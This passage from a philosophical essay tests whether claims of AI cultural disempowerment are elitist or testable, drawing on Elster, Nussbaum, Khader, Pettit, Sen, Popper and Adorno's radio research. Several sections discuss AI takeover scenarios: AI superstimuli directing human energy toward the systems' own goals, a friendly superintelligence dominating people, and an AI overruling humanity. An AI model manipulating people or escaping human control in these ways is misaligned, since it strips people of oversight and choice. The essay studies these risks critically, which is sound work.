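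The example works because almost everyone would rather not breathe poison. We have no such shared preference about music to start from. If people in one city loved AI ballads and those in the next preferred the local choir, we couldn't tell from that difference which city somebody was dominating, since a choir influences people too.

Lukes's definition also leaves out part of what worries people about AI and culture. If AI systems steered everyone's taste in songs without harming anyone's interests, they would have no power over people in his sense. Under the influence claim, this would still be a loss, because people would no longer steer culture themselves.

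### Wants that adjust to what is possible

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined a more specific way that wants can go wrong. In an old fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (1982) uses the fox to question the idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, but if we count only satisfied wants, keeping them from him does him no harm.

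Elster called this adaptive preference formation. A critic can point it out without judging the quality of the grapes or finding someone to blame, since the fox can change its mind even if nobody advertised against grapes or profited from the change.

Elster finds such a want suspect because it forms without the person noticing the process. A violinist with arthritis might decide to take up singing, practise hard and come to love it. She has adjusted to what is possible, but she did it knowingly, so this isn't a case of sour grapes. The person with the want is therefore badly placed to test it, because if it did come from sour grapes, she won't be aware of that. An observer has to work out what caused the want, and the best evidence would come from making the rejected option available and seeing whether she changes her mind.

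Elster's test rules out one explanation for why the listener likes AI ballads, which is that she has nothing else to play. Elster says that if a person is free to do something and free not to do it, and knows this, then necessity can't explain why she wants to do it. The listener can play millions of other tracks on the same service for the same price.

Some of her other wants might not pass so easily. If her parents couldn't afford music lessons, she may have decided as a child that she was unmusical and that playing an instrument was boring. Someone could offer her a year of free cello lessons and see whether she still thinks so. The result would be evidence about what she had missed, though she might come to like the cello because she likes the teacher.

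Showing that a want is adaptive doesn't show that the person would be better off without it. Most people stop wanting to be professional footballers by the age of thirty, and it would be cruel to make them want it again. Elster's argument gives us a reason not to treat the fox's contentment as proof that keeping the grapes from him was fair. But the grapes may really have been sour, and the argument doesn't show how much he would have enjoyed them.

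### Adaptive preferences and the charge of insult

Philosophers who write about poverty took up Elster's idea because people in terrible conditions sometimes say they are content. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. Women there earned less than men and had no chance of promotion, but Jayamma didn't think she was being wronged. Nussbaum argues that a government shouldn't conclude from her lack of complaint that nothing is wrong.

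Nussbaum judges such cases by a list of things that every person should be able to do, such as live in good health, move about safely, and play. She doesn't require anyone to do them, so a woman with plenty of food may still choose to fast. By the same rule, the AI listener should have a real chance to hear and make other kinds of music, but Nussbaum would not object if the listener had that chance and preferred AI ballads.

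This test uses evidence about people's circumstances, which a researcher can check by looking at wages, schools and clinics. The difficulty is that a philosopher decided what belongs on the list, even though Nussbaum revised it after talking to people in several countries. If Jayamma rejected something on it, Nussbaum would have to decide whether Jayamma had found a mistake or had adapted to her circumstances.

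Serene Khader, another American philosopher, thinks much of this literature insults the people it describes. In her chapter *Adaptive Preferences*, she argues that defining these preferences as a lack of autonomy makes us especially likely to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. An official who believes a woman's wants aren't really hers has little reason to ask her about them. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that she accuses Nussbaum and other Western liberal feminists of portraying women as mere victims of backward cultures. The reviewer doubts that Nussbaum holds all the views Khader attributes to her.

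Khader's own definition covers a preference that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we believe the person might change if she examined it and her conditions improved. Khader doesn't say the conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to suggest that the person is only a victim. She also thinks people generally want to flourish, even if they fail to want it in some part of their lives.

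She warns observers about three mistakes:

1. They may take someone's choice for her deepest preference when she is only making the best of a bad situation.
2. They may overlook a trade-off that others have forced on her. A woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV may care a great deal about her health, but she may also depend on him for money and physical safety.
3. They may see an unfamiliar way of living well and take it for deprivation.

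Critics of AI music could make the same mistakes. The listener may play AI ballads because she works nights and can't go to concerts. Perhaps she would love to sing in a choir, but the rehearsals clash with her shifts. Or her way of enjoying music may be a good one, even if it looks sad to a record collector.

To avoid these mistakes, Khader wants public institutions and the people concerned to deliberate together about what flourishing means and how to change those people's conditions. This is a much better answer to MacIntyre than Marcuse's, because the people have a say before anyone has liberated them and can tell the observer he has misunderstood.

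The reviewer raises some good objections. Khader argues that people are autonomous partly because calling them non-autonomous has bad effects, but an insulting description can still be true. She also allows that a person can act rationally on an adaptive preference, and the reviewer asks why we shouldn't then just call it a choice made under bad conditions. Khader also admits that some people really don't prefer to flourish. If such a person still disagrees after a long and respectful conversation, the observer has to overrule her or give up.

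Khader designed the idea for severe deprivation. It might apply to a listener who stopped sleeping or eating properly to keep listening. But if a listener has a job, friends and an ordinary life, three hours of AI ballads a day don't conflict with her *basic* flourishing. A critic who calls her taste an adaptive preference is applying a term meant for people who lack food or safety to someone who listens to dull music.

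### What the tests imply for the listener

The five tests give different results for the contented listener who streams AI songs for three hours a day.

| Test | What would count against her want | Who judges | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent judges | Almost everyone who knows and can enjoy both AI songs and the alternatives prefers the alternatives | A panel of experienced listeners | Unknown until someone assembles the panel, and she may be an exception to its verdict |
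| Second-order desires | She wishes that the songs didn't have such a hold on her | The listener | She passes if she is at ease with her habit |
| Freedom from domination | She would lose the taste if nobody had power over her | The critic proposes an answer, and she confirms or rejects it once she is free | Open, because nobody has said which power to remove |
| Adjustment to the feasible | She likes the songs only because she can't have anything else | An observer who traces the cause | She passes for recorded music, but perhaps not for concerts or lessons |
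| Adaptive preferences | The habit harms her basic flourishing, she formed it in bad conditions, and she might give it up in better ones | An observer, in discussion with her on Khader's version | She passes unless the habit damages the rest of her life |

Only Frankfurt's test lets the listener alone judge her wants, and only if we don't ask where her second-order desires came from. Khader gives her a large say, but an observer still decides that her case needs discussing. Geuss gives her the final word once she is free, as Marcuse also promised, but until then the critic may make most of the judgments. Mill would let other listeners decide. Elster's test needs someone who can see a cause of her wants that she can't, and Nussbaum's needs someone to write the list.

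Marcuse's distinction seems to require wants that no society has shaped, and nobody has such wants. Geuss and Lukes face the same problem if being free of domination means being free of everyone's influence. Children, for example, learn what music is from the people who sing to them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that if autonomy required us to be the ultimate source of our own desires, no one would have it. It suggests that autonomy requires only that we be able to assess our desires critically.

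This more modest idea makes the task manageable, but the problem remains because social conditioning can also affect how we assess our desires. Procedural versions of Frankfurt's test therefore need a criterion for which influences spoil a person's reflection. Mill's judges are also shaped by their upbringing, and most of them probably learned one kind of music long before the other. He can allow for this by choosing judges with different backgrounds, though each judge's background will still have some influence.

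Elster, Khader and, at least in the pollution example, Lukes can compare a person's situation with one that differs in a specific way, such as a less powerful steel company, a safer home or a year of free lessons. They don't need to imagine someone untouched by any culture. If her wants change, the old situation probably helped to sustain the old wants. This doesn't show that she secretly wanted something else all along, an inference Berlin warned against.

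The comparison can also count against the critic. The listener might take the lessons, play the cello well by the end of the year, and go back to her AI ballads. The critic could still say the ballads are bad, but he could no longer say she likes them because she never had the chance to learn an instrument.

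## What the claim of AI cultural disempowerment says

Suppose every listener in a country passes these tests. They have all tried the cello, prefer AI ballads, and on reflection are glad they do. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture could still apply to them, because it starts from how people make culture and pass it on, and doesn't depend on anyone being unhappy.

### Why culture has needed people

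Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They borrow the term "cultural variant" from the study of cultural evolution, where it means anything people can copy from one another, such as a recipe, a prayer or a way of settling quarrels. Some variants spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread at people's expense, because people are vulnerable to them or are forced to take part.

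Both kinds have always needed human hosts. According to the argument, useful variants therefore tended to spread further, because the communities that adopted them did well. Harmful variants could do only limited damage, because a community that ruined itself for a belief usually lost out to its neighbours, and the belief disappeared with it. Natural selection similarly produces some animal welfare without aiming at it, since an animal that enjoys eating is more likely to stay well fed.

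People also guide culture on purpose when they teach, criticise, moderate websites and decide what to make. Kulveit and colleagues think we notice these efforts more easily than culture's underlying dependence on human hosts, because nobody has ever seen a culture without human hosts.

This dependence tied culture to human welfare only loosely, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. A harmful practice could last if it brought some compensating benefit. Competition between communities also favoured practices that helped a community survive, whether or not they made its members happy. A warlike creed might make its believers miserable and still help them conquer a happier neighbouring people. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who studied competition between states, as saying that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". So the argument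 assumes only that there was a limit on how badly culture could serve people, which AI might remove, and not that culture served them well in the past.

### What AI could change

The printing press and the video camera changed how people made and spread culture, but people still did the writing, filming, reading and watching. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thinking in all these roles. If AI systems make songs, recommend them and choose which ones to build on, some songs may succeed because AI systems can easily process and copy them, even if people gain nothing from them.

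Their example is Sydney, a moody, defensive character that Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, would then adopt a similar manner after a few lines of prompting.

Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily, though they say it did little harm. But people did much of the spreading, presumably because they found Sydney entertaining, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent the behaviour. The case shows that a pattern can travel from model to model through training data, but not that it could survive if people wanted to be rid of it. The fraudulent streams on Deezer are closer to a culture that doesn't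 need people, since AI-made songs collect plays without a real audience. But people run that fraud for money and could stop.

Speed is a separate danger. Even if AI systems only tried to please people, they could test far more versions of a story or slogan than human writers can, and find the ones people can't resist. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the results could be "simultaneously appealing and deeply harmful". Societies slowly learned to be wary of spam and online radicalisation, but would have less time to learn about each new danger.

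People would have good reasons to adopt AI anyway. It can offer more patience and affection than most people get from their friends, and it cheaply makes stories and pictures to suit each customer's taste. Once enough conversation and entertainment pass through AI, anyone who avoids it will miss much of what other people are talking about.

*Who's in Charge?* mainly studies how individual users lose power in their conversations with AI, but it also suggests how the wider change might begin. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. A newspaper whose journalists let AI draft every article might charge less and outsell one whose journalists write their own. If the drafts expressed values that the journalists wouldn't have chosen, those values would spread because of the lower price, even though a human editor approved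 every page.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes as never before but becomes marginal. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and show it to more people, but their cultures have little influence in the countries where they live.

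Under AI cultural disempowerment, AI would make most entertainment and teaching material, though people would still be its audience. Some human creators would work in small niches, and others would direct AI systems. Human creators might also increasingly tailor their work to AI audiences, as people who make online videos already tailor theirs to recommendation algorithms.

The paper calls this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", but objects that people would be much less able to steer culture. The comparison with Indigenous peoples makes the outcome sound worse. Those cultures became marginal through conquest, and few of the people concerned would probably call that history "not obviously bad". But conquest also took land and lives, so the comparison doesn't show how bad it would be to lose only influence over culture.

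Absolute disempowerment covers several worse possibilities. Culture might change too fast for people to understand it or benefit from it. Ideologies that ruin their believers have tended to die out, which limits the harm they do, but AI systems might keep them going. AI systems might also produce superstimuli, content that appeals to human weaknesses far more strongly than today's social media, and use it to direct people's energy towards the systems' own goals. At the extreme, nearly all culture would pass between AI systems and serve their purposes.

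### Harm and lost influence

The warnings about superstimuli and harmful ideologies are welfare claims, while the warning that people will be less able to steer culture is an influence claim. Kulveit and colleagues often combine the two. Just after saying that people would lose the ability to steer culture, they explain that people are already prone to harmful ideologies and hyper-engaging content, and that the damage may grow if nobody can keep these in check. In this argument, influence matters because it protects welfare. They go further when discussing the economy, saying that losing the ability to direct resources would be an enormous loss even if quality of life didn't fall. They don't explicitly make the same argument about culture.

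The elitism charge is stronger against the welfare claims. Anyone who calls a programme appealing but harmful is using a standard other than the audience's enjoyment. Some such standards are hardly controversial, and nobody needs refined taste to object to an ideology that persuades people to starve themselves. But if people happily watch AI television for six hours a day and their health and friendships don't suffer, a critic who calls it harmful has to say what they should be doing instead, which puts him in much the same position as Adorno.

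The influence claim doesn't depend on whether the programmes are good. Someone who loves AI television could agree that people no longer decide what it is like. Researchers could also collect evidence without judging quality, for example by measuring how much widely watched content is still made by people, as Kulveit and colleagues propose.

However, the claim still requires value judgements elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of several ways AI could end or permanently disempower humanity, observes that somebody has to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent. A critic who counted publishers' and film directors' decisions as influence, but ignored millions of people typing requests into a song generator, would also be open to the charge of elitism.

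In one footnote, the paper defines alignment, for a culture as well as for an AI system, as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want. In another, it acknowledges that culture shapes what humans want. This creates a further difficulty, because a culture could then become better aligned by reducing people's wants, just as Elster's fox could satisfy all his wants by giving up on the grapes. Suppose a viewer wants ten kinds of programme and can find only six. If AI television makes her lose interest in the other four, the share of her wants that the culture satisfies rises from 60% to 100%, although nobody has made a new programme.

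Kulveit and colleagues reply, in the same footnote, that we can still study how cultural patterns affect welfare even if culture largely determines preferences. That is true of aspects of welfare such as health and lifespan. But the reply shifts the question from what people want to what is good for them, and the charge of elitism is strongest on that second question.

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published at a machine learning conference in July, says that society's dependence on people helped align it with human "preferences". The abstract of the January 2025 version says "interests". The new word fits the paper's definition better, but it makes the difficulty worse, because AI could probably change what people prefer more easily than what is good for them. Sahoo thinks such a change in preferences would be so hard to notice that people couldn't rely on boycotts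 and elections to stop it. This also makes his claim hard to test.

### Who pays for culture

One objection from within AI safety research is that the argument gives too much weight to who supplies culture and too little to who buys it. If people still own most of the wealth, AI systems will write songs for human customers, even if they write every song. A movement that preached human extinction would have trouble finding buyers. Users of an exploitative app would visibly do badly, and other people would copy those who had avoided it.

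On this view, a story in which people lose control of culture is plausible only if it also assumes either that AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their owners don't share, or that a few people come to hold most of the wealth and power. Both are serious dangers, but researchers were already worried about them. Without misalignment, people could ask honest AI advisers where culture was heading, and since the change would be gradual, they would have time to respond. They might even be wise to let such systems make many decisions for them.

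This objection is strong against the extreme outcomes, because customers have an obvious reason not to pay for something that would ruin them. It is weaker against relative disempowerment. Customers can choose only from what is on offer, as Adorno said of his multiple-choice questionnaire, and the culture they already consume helps shape what they ask for next. Companies might also find that flattering AI sells better than honest AI, and stop offering the honest kind even though they know how to build it. This could happen without anyone seizing power. How far culture would drift depends on the strength of these pressures, which neither the argument nor the objection measures.

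The influence claim also has to specify whose influence it refers to, because power over culture could be concentrated in a few people. If ten executives decided what the world's AI systems produced, humans would still be steering culture, but almost everyone would have no more say than if no human were steering it.

### What contented people would lose

The influence claim is hardest to defend in a case where nothing else has gone wrong. People are healthy and happy, AI makes nearly all their culture, and they would endorse the result after informed thought. Some people say they would welcome such a life. In 2015 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said that people would want to be "the family pet" of future AI and have it look after them.

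Such a pet isn't free on the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he compares three theories. For the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, a person is unfree only when something stops her from doing what she wants. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. He thought that all of a person's options should be open, including those she doesn't want to take. Pettit adds that no one should have the power to close them at will. On his account, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases is still unfree, because the master could stop him.

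By this standard, the listeners could be content and still not be free. If a company could alter or withdraw their music whenever it liked, and they couldn't hold it accountable, they would be under its control even if it never used that power. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this standard to a superintelligent AI that wishes us well. Sparrow argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can challenge its decisions and, in the end, stop it. He assumes the AI could defeat any human attempt to control it, but the milder versions of the cultural disempowerment claim don't need that assumption.

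Pettit's account is less helpful if nobody is in control. He thinks only agents can dominate, meaning people, companies or other bodies that can act on a will of their own. In his view, unequal laws and customs matter because they put some agents in a position to dominate others. Kulveit and colleagues, however, emphasise that people could lose influence without anyone intending it. Pettit finds it implausible to object to impersonal forces merely because nobody has taken charge of them. If that were a good objection, he says, people ought to regulate changes in their language, as the Académie française does. English speakers stopped saying "thou" without deciding to collectively, and they don't seem less free as a result.

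Other philosophers think a system can dominate people by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* describes Gwilym David Blunt's example of a legislator who builds machines to enforce his will against an oppressed group and then dies. Nobody can reprogram the machines, and the dead legislator can't dominate anyone, so if the group is dominated, the system must be doing it. AI-made culture that nobody could change would resemble these machines more than it resembles the loss of "thou". But the machines force people to obey, while a recommendation system that offers ballads doesn't force anyone to listen. Non-domination therefore explains what is wrong when someone controls culture, but leaves it unclear what is wrong when nobody does.

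The Indian economist Amartya Sen answers differently. He distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, explains as her pursuit of goals she has chosen and has reason to value. These goals need not benefit her; she might, for example, care more about protecting a forest than about her own comfort.

In *Development as freedom*, Sen (2000) imagines a dictator who orders everybody to do the same work and buy the same goods they would have chosen in a free market. They end up with the same incomes and possessions, but they have lost the freedom to decide. He supports this with the case of planters in the American South who, after the abolition of slavery, offered freed people more than twice their former incomes to go on working in gangs, and still couldn't keep the gangs together.

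The freed people's refusal of gang labour is good evidence that people will give up a lot of money for control over their lives, though gang labour was also brutal. But they weren't content with the old arrangement, so their refusal doesn't show what contented people would lose. Sen answers that case with a claim about value, that a rich person excluded from public debate has lost a freedom even if she has no interest in debating. The listener could likewise lose her say over music without missing it.

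The elitism charge is also hard to apply to Sen's position. When economic change threatens a tradition, he wants the people who live with that tradition to decide whether to keep it. He explicitly denies this authority to elite "guardians" and cultural "experts". Under his approach, Adorno and the companies that make AI ballads would have no more say over them than any other listener. Sen would not leave the decision to political rulers either, and Kulveit and colleagues have their own worries about giving states that power.

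People can have agency without doing everything themselves. Keleher points out that she doesn't want to choose the route of every letter she posts. Sen says a person has "effective freedom" when others are in control but do what that person would choose, because that person would choose it. In Keleher's example, Alex wants chocolate cake. Alex's effective freedom grows if Bailey bakes one because Alex wants it, but not if Bailey bakes it by mistake.

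AI systems could therefore make all the music in the world without reducing anyone's effective freedom, provided they made what people would choose and did so for that reason. A service that picks songs only because they keep subscribers listening doesn't meet this condition, even if they are the songs subscribers would choose. But the condition is much easier to meet if the service can change what people would choose. If Bailey had spent years training Alex to want chocolate cake, we would hesitate to say that baking one respects Alex's agency.

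A third answer is that people may need to change course later. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could weaken the usual ways of correcting mistakes and leave humanity unable to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A country that left its music to AI for ten years but could take it back at any time would have lost much less than one that could not.

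Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will badly want a different culture in fifty years' time, and that being stuck with the old one would cost them an amount *L*. If keeping their influence would give them an even chance of fixing the problem, its expected value today is

0.10 × 0.50 × *L* = 0.05*L*.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why contented people might pay something now to keep human composers, editors and music schools going, even if they don't enjoy steering culture or think it valuable in itself. Similarly, Sugden's thirty-year-old has reason to want a larger pension even though she doesn't know what she will spend it on.

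This argument is strongest if people might later stop being content. If AI-made culture shaped their wants so thoroughly that they never came to want anything else, they would never use the option to change. Someone could still say they ought to want a change, but that would again be a claim about their welfare, and its proponent would still have to explain what is bad for them.

People can also use their influence badly. In *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024), a reply to Sparrow, Morgan Luck imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI that could overrule people would stop them, and he thinks this would be the better future. A full calculation of the value of human influence would have to subtract the harm people might do with it.

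### Whether influence is worth prizing

Contented people could reply that they don't care who steers culture. Kulveit and colleagues give them some support in a footnote about preferences, where they write that many past cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individuality and freedom wrong or incomprehensible. A critic who tells happy people that they have lost something essential may only be promoting the ideals of his own class. Writers and researchers spend their working lives trying to influence what other people think, so they are likely to value influence more than most people do.

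Luck questions whether we should want as much freedom as possible. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing parents' power over their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more than the freedom they would gain. Luck grants that adults aren't children, but he thinks the example shows that domination is sometimes permissible. He would accept domination by an agent that left us as free as possible and interfered only when interfering was right, though he isn't confident that a friendly AI would act this way.

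Power that could be abused is also common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that anyone persuasive could talk gullible people out of their savings. If the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, we already live with a lot of it, and AI-made culture would need to be worse in some particular way to raise a distinct concern.

Bales distinguishes three possible meanings of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Domination is illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is people's loss of the ability to build a good life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. He mostly leaves open how bad each would be, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's. The contented listeners aren't incapacitated, and they may not be dominated. Their complaint would have to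 be about disenfranchisement, the loss an individual is least likely to notice, since one listener already has almost no influence over culture.

The rejoinder shows that influence isn't obviously worth more than satisfaction, but ranking satisfaction first is also a contestable ideal. Many religious and political traditions put duty, truth or independence above contentment, so telling followers of those traditions that only contentment counts also imposes a standard on them.

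The two ideals also differ in which choices they leave open. People who still have influence over culture can hand it to AI and take it back if they regret it, but people who have permanently lost it can do neither. For a similar reason, Mill thought people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, since they would be using their freedom to give up all later use of it. This is a reason for people to keep some influence over culture, even if they don't value it much now.

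In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose their influence over culture through millions of individual choices, such as picking a cheaper song or a more patient companion, without anyone deciding that this should happen. A listener who endorses her playlist isn't endorsing that result. To find out whether she would, somebody would have to tell her that people might lose the ability to change the culture they live in, perhaps permanently. If she understood this and still approved, it would be hard to complain on her behalf. Her children would have a stronger complaint, because they would inherit the arrangement without having agreed to it.

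## Whether claims about captured preferences can be tested

Suppose somebody explains all this to the listener and she still approves. A critic can reply that her preferences are captured, meaning that the AI-made culture she is judging has shaped the wants she judges it by. He may be right, but he could say the same of anyone who disagreed with him, so he needs evidence that doesn't depend on her answers.

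### Popper's complaint

In *Science*, Popper (1962) recalls meeting this kind of reply in Vienna in 1919, when he was working with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper told him about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately used the theory to explain the case, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

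Popper illustrates the problem with two men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other dies trying to save a child. On Adler's theory, both men needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Freud's theory explains both acts just as easily. Popper couldn't think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. Admirers of the theories considered this a strength, but Popper came to see it as a weakness.

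Einstein's theory of gravity was different because it implied that starlight would bend as it passed the sun. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and finding no bending would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who don't hold the theory would expect to fail. He also thought that investigators have to agree beforehand on what would refute the theory.

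Adorno drew on Marx and Freud, and his account of listeners has the features Popper disliked. Popper's friends attributed other people's doubts to class interest or repression, much as Adorno attributed listeners' anger at critics to shame. Popper also complained that the idea of ambivalence makes it hard to agree on what would count against psychoanalysis. Adorno used ambivalence in this way when he treated both a fan's enthusiasm and her mockery of last year's hits as symptoms.

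This doesn't make Adorno wrong. Popper thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and that nearly all scientific theories grow out of untestable myths. He objected to citing everyday observations as support for a theory that no observation could contradict. But when Adorno replied to a lecture by Popper in 1961, he was surprised by how much they agreed on, as he says in *Zur Logik der Sozialwissenschaften* (2004).

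### What enjoyment can confirm

We can't expect to strictly refute most claims about audiences. One thriving fan doesn't disprove a critic's claim that a culture usually harms people. It is more useful to compare how likely an observation would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Popper would have resisted this because he denied that evidence can support a theory inductively, as Norton explains in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*. But the comparison keeps the part of his complaint that matters here.

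Suppose we think a culture is as likely as not to harm the people who live in it, and we then learn that a typical member enjoys it. As with heavily promoted songs, enjoyment tells us nothing if it is 90% likely either way. If it is 60% likely in a harmful culture and 90% likely in a harmless one, then

P(harm | enjoyment) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4.

The probability of harm falls from 50% to 40%. If she hadn't enjoyed it, the probability would have risen to 80%. The table also includes a critic who thinks harmful cultures are especially good at keeping people happy.

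| Chance of enjoyment if the culture is harmful | Chance of enjoyment if it is harmless | Probability of harm if she enjoys it | Probability of harm if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |

The last row shows what Adorno would have to accept if he called contentment a symptom of harm. Each contented listener would raise the probability of harm slightly, but each discontented one would lower it a great deal. Contentment and discontent can't both be evidence of harm. The chances of enjoying and not enjoying something add up to 100%, so if harm makes one more likely, it makes the other less likely.

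He could avoid this by predicting something more specific than enjoyment, for example that fans of harmful music love a song wildly for three months and then despise it. This is a fair prediction, and it would make both the love and the contempt relevant. But a fan who still loved the song after twenty years would count against him.

The percentages are invented, and critics and fans would disagree about what they should be. To estimate them, researchers would need to identify some harmful cultures by a standard other than enjoyment, such as health or friendship, and see how many people enjoyed living in them. They can't do this if a critic says the only sign of harm is a contentment he distrusts.

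### A loss that hides itself

Sahoo calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing" because it would change the wants that could let people notice it. By contrast, people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering.

A real danger could go unnoticed by the people it harms. Carbon monoxide has no smell and can leave people too drowsy to realise that it is poisoning them, but a detector still goes off because it doesn't rely on how they feel. Sahoo's claim therefore rules out people's own sense of loss as evidence, but it doesn't rule out all evidence.

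Sahoo's definition of the process, which he calls memetic capture, makes it hard to test because it requires that "humans can no longer recognise the displacement as such". If capture were complete, nobody would complain. But nobody would complain about a culture that suited them either, so silence is weak evidence at best. Complaints are more informative because, on this definition, they show that capture isn't complete, and plenty of people complain about AI slop today. Sahoo can fairly answer that the process has only begun, but he then needs some measure of how far it has gone.

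His main precedent also fits the claim badly. He argues that social media algorithms radicalised politics and eroded trust, and that the harm continued because governments acted late, communities had no formal say and companies operated across borders. These reasons explain why people failed to stop a harm that many could see, but they don't show that people had stopped minding it.

Researchers could look for concealed change by asking people now what they would count as a loss, then asking again in ten years and comparing the answers. If a woman says today that her town should always have its own musicians, and later says she doesn't care, her wants have changed whether or not she noticed. Researchers could test whether AI caused the change by comparing towns that adopted it at different times, ideally assigned at random. They would still have to decide whether the change was a loss, because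 people also change their minds when they learn something.

Sahoo wants governments to act before people's preferences are captured, using assemblies of citizens whose judgement is still sound. But if people can't notice when their own preferences have been captured, the members' confidence in their judgement doesn't show that it is still sound.

### Measuring the radio audience

Adorno had a chance to test his ideas at the Princeton Radio Research Project, where he quarrelled with its director, Paul Lazarsfeld, about what to measure. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, the researchers studied taste by having listeners press a button to show whether they liked a song. Adorno refused to treat these reactions as the basic evidence and wanted to know what had produced them.

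Lazarsfeld couldn't easily let Adorno find out. *Data dependencies and funding prospects* (Pooley, 2021) explains that the Rockefeller Foundation had agreed to pay only for research on audiences within the existing system of commercial radio. Frank Stanton, a researcher at the broadcaster CBS, had helped draft the proposal and became an associate director. The project also depended on CBS and its rival NBC for data. When Adorno wrote that the decisive information lay in how the industry produced music, Lazarsfeld reminded him that the grant's terms were binding.

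Both men had a point. If 70 of 100 listeners press the button for one song and 30 for another, we know which song more of them preferred that evening. We don't know which button they would have pressed if the radio had played the second song for the previous month. Finding out would take an experiment that varied what people heard, and neither the buttons nor Adorno's analysis of the music could replace it.

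Adorno did some empirical work, interviewing listeners and, with help from the project's staff, surveying large numbers of them. *Current of Music* (2006), a collection of his writings for the project, includes an item on an experiment about whether people preferred the material of two popular songs or its treatment. The experiment bears directly on his claim that arrangements only decorate a standard product.

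In classifying listeners, Adorno described a type, mainly women, who treat music as an image of a male partner and yield to it, and he took their weeping as a sign of this. Lazarsfeld objected that the description was too abstract and had no empirical validity. The idea about male partners is hard to test, but Adorno also claimed that musicians practically never weep at music, and a researcher could have checked that by observing musicians at a concert.

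Adorno's best-known audience evidence was fan letters to an educational station in the Midwest. The writers praised its classical programme in much the same terms, saying it widened their horizons and they could no longer bear trashy jazz. Adorno concluded that they were repeating the announcer's language, like a shopper who asks the baker for "delicious, golden crispy Bond Bread". Robert Hullot-Kentor, who edited *Current of Music*, quotes a similar letter to a station in Ames, Iowa, and thinks it shows a listener hoping to improve herself.

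Stock phrases would be likely on either reading, because few people have the vocabulary to describe a symphony and most would borrow it. It would have been more informative to compare the letters with the announcer's scripts, and with letters to a station whose announcer talked differently. If the phrases changed with the announcer, Adorno would have been right about where they came from, though the writers might still have loved the music.

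Nobody settled the quarrel with evidence. In an October 1939 talk attended by network officials, Adorno said that radio music kept listeners from thinking critically about society. John Marshall, the foundation's officer, made further funding conditional on Adorno's departure. Marshall wrote in his diary that such work would put the industry on the defensive and make it less willing to improve. Pooley reports that Lazarsfeld tried and failed to arrange a compromise.

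Adorno had dismissed the project's work as "administrative research". Lazarsfeld adopted the label and defended it in a 1941 essay, recommending in a footnote the research directors of CBS and NBC as the best source of material on radio. Relying on the networks was practical, but researchers who may ask only which programmes people like can't discover that the industry has shaped those preferences. Such research was therefore unlikely to refute the industry's claim to give people what they want, even if Adorno's theory was also hard to refute.

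### The royal wedding

Adorno later helped run a study whose results went against his views. In 1966 Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands married the German diplomat Claus von Amsberg. Television and illustrated magazines covered the wedding extensively, and the Frankfurt Institute for Social Research studied how the German public responded. Adorno describes the results in his late essay "Free Time".

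Adorno and his colleagues expected viewers to take the wedding as seriously as the media did, and to overrate the importance of famous individuals compared with social forces. The interviewers asked people for their immediate reactions, then asked control questions about the event's political significance. Many who had watched breathlessly were quite realistic about how little it mattered. Adorno admitted that his expectations had been "too simplistic", and called the study a textbook example of how research can correct critical theory.

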